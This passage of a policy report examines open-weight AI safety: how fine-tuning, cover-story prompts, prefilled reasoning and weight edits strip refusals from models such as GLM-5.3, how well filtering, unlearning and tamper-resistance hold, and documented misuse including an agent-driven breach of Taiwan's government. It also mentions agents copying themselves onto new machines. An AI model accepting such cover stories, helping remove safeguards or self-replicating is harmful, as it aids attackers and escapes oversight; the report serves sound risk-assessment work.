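Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless examples and found that they refused less often afterwards, though the effect was smaller. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, lists this among the accident risks of open weights. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without knowing it, so it needs to test them again.

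Hosted models have the same weakness if the provider sells fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents on fine-tuning through OpenAI's API to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Providers can screen customers' training examples, but screening can fail. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) disguised their examples well enough to pass OpenAI's checks, and the resulting version of GPT-4 carried out harmful instructions 99% of the time. But that version was on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could delete it, close the account or stop selling fine-tuning, whereas Meta could do nothing about an altered Llama 2 on somebody else's machine.

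More recent reviews support these findings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, a developer can only try to make removing safeguards too difficult or expensive for the people it worries about.

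### What prompts alone achieved against GLM-5.2

People can sometimes misuse a model through wording alone, without changing its weights. CAISI tested this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

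GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when a request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. The tasks stated no bad intentions, so they would not trigger a refusal in a model that has learned to react to such statements.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether and how fully each model answered, but didn't check whether the answers were right. It tested the American models with their surrounding filters on, as the public gets them, while GLM-5.2 had only its training. This is a fair comparison of what a would-be attacker faces, but it can't show which developer better trained its model to refuse.

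GLM-5.2's built-in protection against hijacking did rather well. CAISI tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that it read as an agent. None of 31 publicly available attacks ever succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but easier than the closed American ones. An agent's owner has good reason to keep this protection, since it stops strangers from taking over the agent. Built-in safeguards are much more likely to last when they protect the person who holds the weights.

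CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound, because it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with altered weights.

### What Anthropic did to GLM-5.3

Anthropic did alter the weights of the next model. Its paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) breaks this range down by method. Anthropic tried three methods, 50 times each.

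GLM-5.3 went along with the attack in 64% of runs after Anthropic told it in a prompt that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. With only 50 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 76%. Anyone can try this kind of cover story on a hosted model too, though Claude refused when Anthropic tried it.

The second method raised the rate to 92% by supplying the opening of the model's reasoning, written as if the model had already agreed. This method doesn't change the weights, but it requires more control over the model than Claude's API gives customers. Users who host a model themselves always have that control.

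For the last method, Anthropic edited GLM-5.3's weights to remove the refusal behaviour, and the model then complied in all 50 runs. In a separate test, the edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before the edit, and it did no worse on science questions.

The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, as Anthropic states, but only the cover story directly compared the two models' safeguards. The other methods failed because customers cannot access the parts of Claude they would need to change. This is a safety advantage of hosting, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would last longer than GLM-5.3's if somebody stole or published Claude's weights.

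The edit took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a team with practice could do it for about $1,200. Both figures are well above the $200 cost in 2023, but GLM-5.3 is also much larger. Its file size suggests around 750 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the largest Llama 2. The model's size therefore probably explains most of the increase, and there is little sign that refusal itself has become harder to remove.

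Tse and colleagues argue that for the largest open models the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That is right about running them, but it is less reassuring about removing the safeguards, because only one person has to do it. If a thousand people download an altered model that cost $4,400 to make, that is $4.40 per person. The framework itself warns that a single altered version can spread to many users, and according to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

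Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, thinks Anthropic's concern may be both genuine and convenient. But readers do not have to trust Anthropic to accept the main result. Anyone with the hardware can repeat the test, CAISI had already warned in July that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, and Z.ai acknowledges this in its own framework.

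Anthropic's claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute. Before anyone altered it, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of plainly harmful requests, which would stop some careless or casual users. Z.ai had also spent two weeks on safety work before publishing the weights. 证券时报 covered Anthropic's report the day after it appeared and quoted no reply from Z.ai, only the company's August description of its safeguards. It also reported that, by Z.ai's count, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work. Those companies, too, can use a model that helps with exploits when the user states no harmful purpose.

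### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If safety training only hides what a model knows, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. The most thorough test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that might teach knowledge useful for biological weapons. To find these documents, they ran a search for suspicious words, which took little compute, and then checked the matches with a small AI classifier.

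The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about the removed subject and did as well as the other models on unrelated questions. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats across 10,000 steps, each a round of adjusting the weights. The filtered models withstood the attack more than ten times longer than models whose developers had added protection after pretraining.

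This is impressive compared with a safeguard that ten examples can weaken, but the attack was still small. Training takes about 6 × W × T arithmetic operations, where W is the number of weights and T the number of tokens. For this attack, the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern data-centre processor can do that in less than a day, so the computing probably cost under $100. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text is harder, but a government laboratory could do it and could also afford a much longer attack.

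Filtering also left a gap that could be exploited without fine-tuning. When the researchers included the missing information in a filtered model's prompt, the model could use it. An agent that searches the web could find some of that information itself. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to understand without help.

Later results are mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This reduced the model's margin above guessing on harmful questions by a third, with little effect on its other abilities. That is a much weaker result than in *Deep Ignorance*. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined models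 trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had tried to exclude. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was also ineffective in OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

From this record, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but does much less for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. Several of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their assessment is not independent. The pattern still makes sense, because a few examples can teach a model to stop refusing, while teaching it a field of biology takes a great many. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, which makes it hard to tell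 why one filter worked and another did not.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But it also discarded many harmless documents, and losing them may make a model worse at subjects such as medicine. A developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. Filters also have to work in every language in the data, and nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

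Filtering looks least promising for hacking. A model learns to attack software from much the same material it uses to learn to write and repair software, and no developer would remove all of that. Casper and colleagues list skills of this kind, which are hard to separate from useful ones, as an open problem. GLM-5.3's sharp rise in hacking skill also came from training after the base model was finished, so filtering the pretraining text would not have prevented it.

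### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, which spares the developer from repeating the expensive pretraining. In a leading early example, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reduced a model's score on weapons-related biology questions from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point.

But unlearning left most of the dangerous knowledge in the model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the dangerous ability by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the subject. Those examples cannot have taught the model about dangerous biology, so the unlearning must have blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations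 of LLM Capabilities*, tested a range of the best unlearning methods and could undo them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had substantially resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps.

Two newer approaches try to make unlearning permanent. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply unlearning to a model and then train a partly scrambled copy of it to imitate the result. The copy learns the behaviour it sees but has little chance to pick up the knowledge still hidden in the first model. In their tests, the copy resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computing. For a leading model, that would still be extremely expensive.

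*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining method that steers what the model learns from dangerous documents into a reserved part of the weights, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps as with the older unlearning method. The developer does not have to label every dangerous document correctly, because related material tends to end up in the reserved part as well. The experiments used tiny models, with at most a few hundred million weights, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on a model like GLM-5.3.

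### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also train a model against simulated attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, and adjusted the original weights to make the attack less effective. They wanted harmful fine-tuning to make little progress while harmless fine-tuning still worked. Customers need harmless fine-tuning because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to want its weights.

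In the team's own tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of attack, but adding them lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by more than ten percentage points. Few developers would accept such a loss in a commercial model if their competitors did not.

The resistance was also fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attacks on this method and a similar one with small changes to the settings, some as minor as presenting the same examples in a different random order. Several attacks that had failed now succeeded. The developers had trained the models to resist the attacks they simulated, but a real attacker can keep trying others on a private machine until one works.

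That experience has made researchers wary of claims that a safeguard will last. A developer can honestly report that its safeguard survived every attack it tried and still be wrong about how long the safeguard will last. It would be more convincing if the developer let outsiders spend several months trying to break the safeguard before it published the weights. It could do this by hosting a version that trusted testers can fine-tune, which it could still withdraw.

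### Measuring the worst case before release

A developer that cannot make its safeguards last can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They removed its refusals, trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained it separately on hacking challenges.

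The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly better at biology and did not advance the state of the art much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, later reached more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues, so OpenAI could not have undone the release.

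This is the most realistic way to test a model that strangers will be able to change, because it assumes they will remove its refusals. It also informed a decision that OpenAI could still make either way. Ordinary safety tests, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, which is only the initial state of an open-weight release.

The result still warrants caution, partly because OpenAI was judging its own product. o3 was also a questionable baseline, because it was a hosted model with surrounding safeguards, and a slightly weaker model without them might be more useful to an attacker. The test covered only the training methods of mid-2025, and holders of the weights can apply later ones.

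The test also requires expensive equipment and staff who can train a model almost as well as its developer can. OpenAI can easily find such staff, but a small company or a university would struggle to. Government institutes could do some of the testing for these smaller organizations if developers gave the institutes the weights early enough.

Tse and colleagues suggest allowing for some of the uncertainty by setting stricter limits for open models. A developer that hosts a model can accept a somewhat higher level of dangerous ability, because its filters and account checks will reduce the risk. A developer that plans to publish should set a lower limit to leave a margin for error. Because the framework comes partly from Z.ai, outsiders can fairly use it to judge the company's next release.

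### Could a lasting safeguard replace a recall?

A safeguard that lasted would have an advantage over a recall because it would be in every copy from the first day. The developer would not need to know who the owners were, reach their machines or get their cooperation. Derivatives would inherit the safeguard too, just as they inherit faults.

But a recall can deal with problems that nobody foresaw, whereas filtering only works on dangers the developer has already thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. No filter for biology or hacking would have prevented that fault. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its users would have had to notice the problem and change versions themselves.

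Attackers can also choose among models. Suppose it costs $1 million to restore a dangerous ability to one open model, while a second model of similar strength has only refusals that a practised team can remove for $1,200. Any sensible attacker will take the second. The expensive safeguard therefore does little to protect the public, although it may protect its developer's reputation. Such safeguards would make a real difference only if every developer of a comparable open model used similar ones, including developers in countries that do not agree on the rules.

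The case for relying on built-in safeguards is strongest in biology. The dangerous knowledge is specialised, a developer can remove much of it without ruining the model for most users, and models trained on filtered data have resisted far more retraining than any others. But the evidence comes mainly from small models and attacks that used fairly few resources. It would justify some extra confidence in publishing a model that has also passed a worst-case test, but not in publishing one that has failed.

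Developers have far fewer ways to build lasting safeguards against hacking. Refusals are easy to remove, filtering the training data would also take away ordinary programming skill, and unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge without erasing it. A developer that discovers a dangerous hacking ability late in testing can train a weaker model, offer the model only as a hosted service without releasing the weights, or publish the weights and accept that some people will use the ability without any safeguards.

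## The record of misuse so far

It is hard to establish how much harm the lack of a central switch for open-weight models has caused, because people cite very different kinds of evidence. Documented harm means somebody lost data, money or privacy, and investigators connected the loss to an open-weight model. Observed use means investigators saw people using such a model for a bad purpose, or discussing such use, but found no victim. Test results alone are weaker evidence, because they show what an attacker could do with a model but not whether any attacker has done it.

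Very few cases count as documented harm in this full sense. Investigators can often see the damage, but they rarely get access to the machine that ran the model.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

The best-known case is a breach of an Asian government's systems. Dream, an Israeli company that sells cyber defence to governments, published an analysis of it on 12 August 2026, based on 1,395 files that the attackers' AI system had produced and that Dream found in an online archive. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the system launched 12 waves of attack over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once. It gained control of 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

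The attackers then turned to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, though it is less clear that they got in. The passage from Dream's post in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the system scanning these organisations for weaknesses, but not stealing from them.

Dream did not name the country, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that foreign hackers had attacked its agencies in July. The ministry's monitoring unit had detected the attacks itself, and a government institute began sending alerts on 20 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, which is a more modest claim than the "fully autonomous attack" in Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents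 to attack Taiwan*. The figures for accounts and records come from Dream.

The harm is well documented, but the role of open weights in it is not. The attackers used OpenClaw and a similar program called Hermes, both of which work with hosted and open-weight models. Several news reports state that the models were open too. But Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck points out in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* that Dream's analysis does not identify the model. The same article refers to "eight open-source AI models", which looks like a misreading of the eight agents.

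A hosted model might also have allowed the attack. The attackers got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as an authorised security test. Claude refused when Anthropic tried a similar cover story, but criminals and spies have still used Claude for real break-ins. With a hosted model, the attackers would have had to go unnoticed by the provider for four days.

### An open-weight model on its developer's servers

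Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a related case two weeks earlier. A Chinese-speaking hacker had connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, but the agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API instead of a self-hosted copy, so DeepSeek could have refused them or closed the account.

OpenAI, whose tools the hacker also tried, refused some requests and disabled an account it believes belonged to the hacker, before the researchers shared their findings with it. Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek did either. The case therefore provides little evidence about self-hosting.

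Working largely alone after a single instruction, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, gave up on one type of software when its attempts failed, searched for a more promising type and tried again. It failed to break into any system, which UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) attributes to ordinary precautions, such as requiring a login.

The hacker did all the confirmed damage through attacks run by hand, taking data from three organisations and gaining control of 11 exposed installations of a programming tool. The hacker may have used OpenAI's coding assistant to prepare these attacks, though the researchers found no record of the conversations. If the hacker did use it, a hosted American model contributed more to the harm than the open-weight Chinese one.

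### Criminal chat tools

Criminals have sold chat tools that don't refuse harmful requests since at least 2023. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext got access to one called WormGPT through a crime forum and used it to write a convincing fraudulent email. WormGPT's seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two later tools with the same name and extracted their hidden instructions. It found that one ran on Mistral AI's open-weight Mixtral, while the other passed its customers' requests to xAI's hosted model Grok.

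Hosted models can therefore support this trade too, although the provider can close the seller's account. Customers increasingly do not need a seller. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said that attackers can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts themselves. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they got past the model's refusals. Neither describes a victim, so this counts only as observed use.

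Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models that people have altered with one popular method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Many of these files may be near-copies that hardly anyone uses. Police and security researchers also have legitimate reasons to want such models.

There is less evidence about the users. On one crime forum, somebody asked how to get a model to help with scam calls. A member of a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. Michigan Public calls such reports anecdotal, and the chat room claim may be false. People have also used popular hosted chatbots to plan violence.

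Analysts also disagree about how much these tools help. Baker told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals who wanted to use AI on a large scale lacked the skill. The failures of the DeepSeek agent fit this view. But Baker spoke in June, two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is much better at exploiting flaws. His point also applies less to fraud, where a criminal needs only a plausible message in the victim's language.

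### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. In the first half of 2026 it identified 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). IWF analysts judged that each image met the legal definition of abuse material.

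Some of the victims are real children whose photographs were altered. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reports that a British service that helps children get images of themselves removed had received 420 reports of images the child believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

The 40% figure covers only still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, a rise of 26,385% according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), which means there were only 13 the year before. Still images must therefore have fallen from about 7,000 in 2024 to roughly 4,500 in 2025, perhaps because offenders had moved to video. The new figure is a rise from a low year, although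 it is still nearly twice the monthly rate of 2024.

These totals do not show how many of the images came from open models, because IWF cannot always tell which program made an image. Open models probably matter a great deal, though. In its first study of the subject, in 2023, IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them. Image models are small enough to run on a home computer, and Civitai's ban could not remove the add-on models that people had already saved.

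Hosted image generators usually check both the request and the finished picture, and would block most such attempts, but these safeguards can fail badly. Around the start of 2026, Grok users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, and the IWF found images of girls that offenders said they had made with it. After an international outcry, xAI restricted the feature for all its users in mid-January, but nobody can impose a similar restriction on everyone who uses Stable Diffusion 1.5.

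Of the three kinds of misuse, this is probably the one where the inability to shut down released models has done the most damage. The harm is certain and widespread, and the offenders have strong reasons to keep their copies and do not need a leading model.

### What Anthropic saw and stopped

People misuse hosted models too, and the documented harm is in some ways greater than with open-weight models. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

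Several of these cases caused serious losses. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A Russian-speaking spy targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with Ukraine or European defence, and took over 300,000 identity records from a government body in North Africa. A single French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14.

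Anthropic banned the accounts, adjusted its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. But the bans often came after the thefts. The activist used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers for a month, and mixed the attacks in with the customers' own traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Some of their break-ins took only a few hours from first access to bulk theft, so a provider would have had to react within the hour to prevent them.

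Anthropic did better against propaganda, which takes longer to have an effect. It removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages but attracted few real readers. But its inquiry into Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside investigators.

Central control also protected Anthropic's newest models fairly well. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Anthropic found no one using Fable or Mythos models for hacking in the period. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it has detected.

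### Why the two records are hard to compare

Misuse is easier to detect on hosted models than on self-hosted ones, so counting cases can make hosted models look more dangerous than open-weight ones. Anthropic's report alone contains more confirmed intrusions than anyone has traced to a self-hosted model. Anthropic could read what its users had asked Claude to do, whereas self-hosting leaves no such record with any provider.

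The number of known cases is the true number multiplied by the share that investigators detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that they detect half of the serious misuse of hosted models but only one in fifty cases involving self-hosted models. Ten known cases of each would then mean 20 actual cases with hosted models and 500 with self-hosted ones. Nobody can correct the count for this difference because the real detection rates are unknown.

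Investigators also tend to find the careless attackers. Dream could study an archive only because the attackers had left it online. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek hacker because the agent, while carrying out an instruction, accidentally exposed the hacker's whole working folder to the internet. A self-hosting attacker who avoids such mistakes may leave no sign of having used AI.

This bias can hide only so much. Victims notice stolen data and ransom demands whatever model the criminals used, and the IWF can find an illegal image without knowing who made it. If self-hosted models had already caused a catastrophe, people would know about it, even if they could not trace it to a model. But they could easily miss a moderate increase in ordinary crime.

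Through the summer of 2026, many of the criminals stole keys to Claude or bought access from dubious resellers, even though they could have downloaded a capable model for free. Presumably they found the hosted model better or did not want to pay for the hardware to run a large one. Either reason will weaken as open models improve and become cheaper to run.

### How far open models lag behind in hacking

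Tests avoid the problem of missing logs but cannot show what criminals actually do. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the lag as the number of months between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well.

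One part of the measurement used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 and was five months behind.

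In the other part, the models had to attack simulated company networks from start to finish. The main network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

The headline figure of four to seven months comes from these results. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The lag has probably shrunk, but the comparison rests on a handful of models. The headline figure also leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking.

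The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker would. Refusals barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

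Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* describes other 2026 experiments in which agents copied open weights to more machines in deliberately weak test networks. Stopping one machine may therefore not be enough.

The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although extra attempts add little when a model always gets stuck at the same step. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access. Someone who runs a model privately pays for machines and electricity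 instead.

### What defenders can do with the months

During the lag, the most capable models are available only through providers that can monitor their use, which gives defenders time to prepare. Software makers can use those models to find flaws in their own products, write patches and get customers to install them before attackers can run an equally capable model without a provider monitoring them.

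In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns against predicting when open models will match them by adding four to seven months to that date, which would give August to November. It does so because the open models it tested had caught up with the abilities closed models had in February, and the gains in April were much larger.

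How far open models lag behind closed ones also differs by skill. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at exploiting flaws. Defenders may therefore have almost no head start on finding flaws, but some months before open models match the best closed ones at exploiting them.

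Four months is long enough to write most patches but often too short to get them installed, as WannaCry showed. Defenders also need access to the best closed models to benefit fully from the lag. A large bank or software company may have that access, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to use AI in their defence and to get the basics of security right, which helps against attackers with any model.

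### Comparing the harm with what existing tools allow

Even a confirmed case of misuse does not show how much harm the open weights added, because the attacker might have caused the same harm without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a test of this added, or marginal, risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' test for marginal risk has six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would do what to whom. They then establish how large the risk is without open models and what defences already exist. Next they look for evidence that open models add to the risk and assess how easily people could defend against the added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In their own examples, they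 judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images. The conclusion about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and needs re-examining.

The Taiwan attack is a suitable case for one. The threat is a capable foreign group that wants government data. That risk was already high. Taiwan's government counted an average of 2.6 million cyberattacks a day from China in 2025, though a great many of these must have been trivial probes. The defences had obvious gaps. According to Lagonsin, some passwords were based on employees' identification numbers, and a system that gave access to several others did not require two-factor authentication. Hogue-Spears notes that ordinary scanning programs have been testing for weaknesses at machine speed for twenty years.

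The agents mainly added labour. Dream's Amir Becker argues that an operation like this used to take a skilled team months, whereas the agents took four days. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, calls the methods "additive, not transformative", because the techniques were familiar and only the speed and the degree of self-direction were new. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, which makes Tenable's restraint more persuasive.

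But hosted models could also have done most of this labour. The French-speaking activist, working alone, used Claude to get into 14 organisations. If the Taiwan attackers had used a hosted model that its provider was monitoring, they would quite possibly still have finished in four days before anybody stopped them, since stolen keys to Claude kept working for weeks. The inability to shut off an open-weight model may therefore have made little difference to this theft.

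Open weights could make more difference to the next attack, because attackers who have them keep a working tool after the first attack is discovered and can improve it before they try again. Defending against this added risk is fairly cheap, because stronger passwords and a second login step would have closed some of the main ways in, whichever model the attackers used.

The largest uncertainty is whether the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines or used one hosted by a provider. If they ran it themselves, the case is the most serious documented harm from a self-hosted model so far. Otherwise, self-hosting played no part, and the provider failed to notice the misuse.

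## Who else can stop a self-hosted model

If the attackers in Taiwan did run an open-weight model on their own machines, they had no reason to stop it, and no provider could have closed their account. To halt the attack, an outsider would have needed some control over the hardware, the model file or the attackers themselves. Cloud companies, download sites, chipmakers, courts and regulators all have a little of this control. How much they have depends on where the model runs, which depends largely on its size.

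### Why large models are easier to cut off

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory while the model runs. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. Accelerators, the data-centre processors that run large models, often have 80 GB of memory each. A model with 744 billion weights, about the size of GLM-5.3, takes up 744 GB at one byte per weight, so running it requires at least ten of these accelerators. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 13.5 GB and fits on one consumer graphics card.

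| Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory for the weights | Least hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1 | 2,800 GB | 35 accelerators of 80 GB |
| 744 billion | 1 | 744 GB | 10 accelerators of 80 GB |
| 744 billion | 0.5 | 372 GB | 5 accelerators of 80 GB |
| 27 billion | 1 | 27 GB | one 32 GB consumer card |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | one 16 GB consumer card |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. That memory grows with the length of the task and the number of agents running at once.

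Most people who want the 744-billion-weight model for a short time will rent the hardware. Anthropic's costs for editing GLM-5.3 work out at about $2 per accelerator-hour. At that price, ten accelerators cost $480 a day, or $1,920 for four days, the length of the attack in Taiwan. Buying them would probably cost well over $100,000. A cloud company can turn off the machines it rents out, but nobody has that power over a graphics card in someone's home.

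But the advantage is shrinking. A compressed version of GLM-5.3 already fits, barely, on an expensive Apple desktop, although it would run too slowly for an attacker who wants eight agents working at once. Newer accelerators have more memory, and three of Nvidia's 288 GB B300s could hold the 744 GB model. Small models are improving too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on one consumer card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A cloud company may therefore be able to block access to a dangerous skill only until a small model acquires it.

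### Cloud companies and hosting providers

A hosting provider that runs an open-weight model for its customers knows which model each customer uses and can read the requests. It can filter them or close an account, much as the developer of a hosted model can.

A company that only rents out machines knows much less. It has the customer's name and payment details, and it can measure how many accelerators the customer uses and how much data leaves them. It might guess from this that the customer is running a large model, but not which model or for what purpose. Cloud companies generally avoid looking inside customers' machines, because businesses would not otherwise trust them with private data. Some rent out machines with encrypted memory, which they cannot read.

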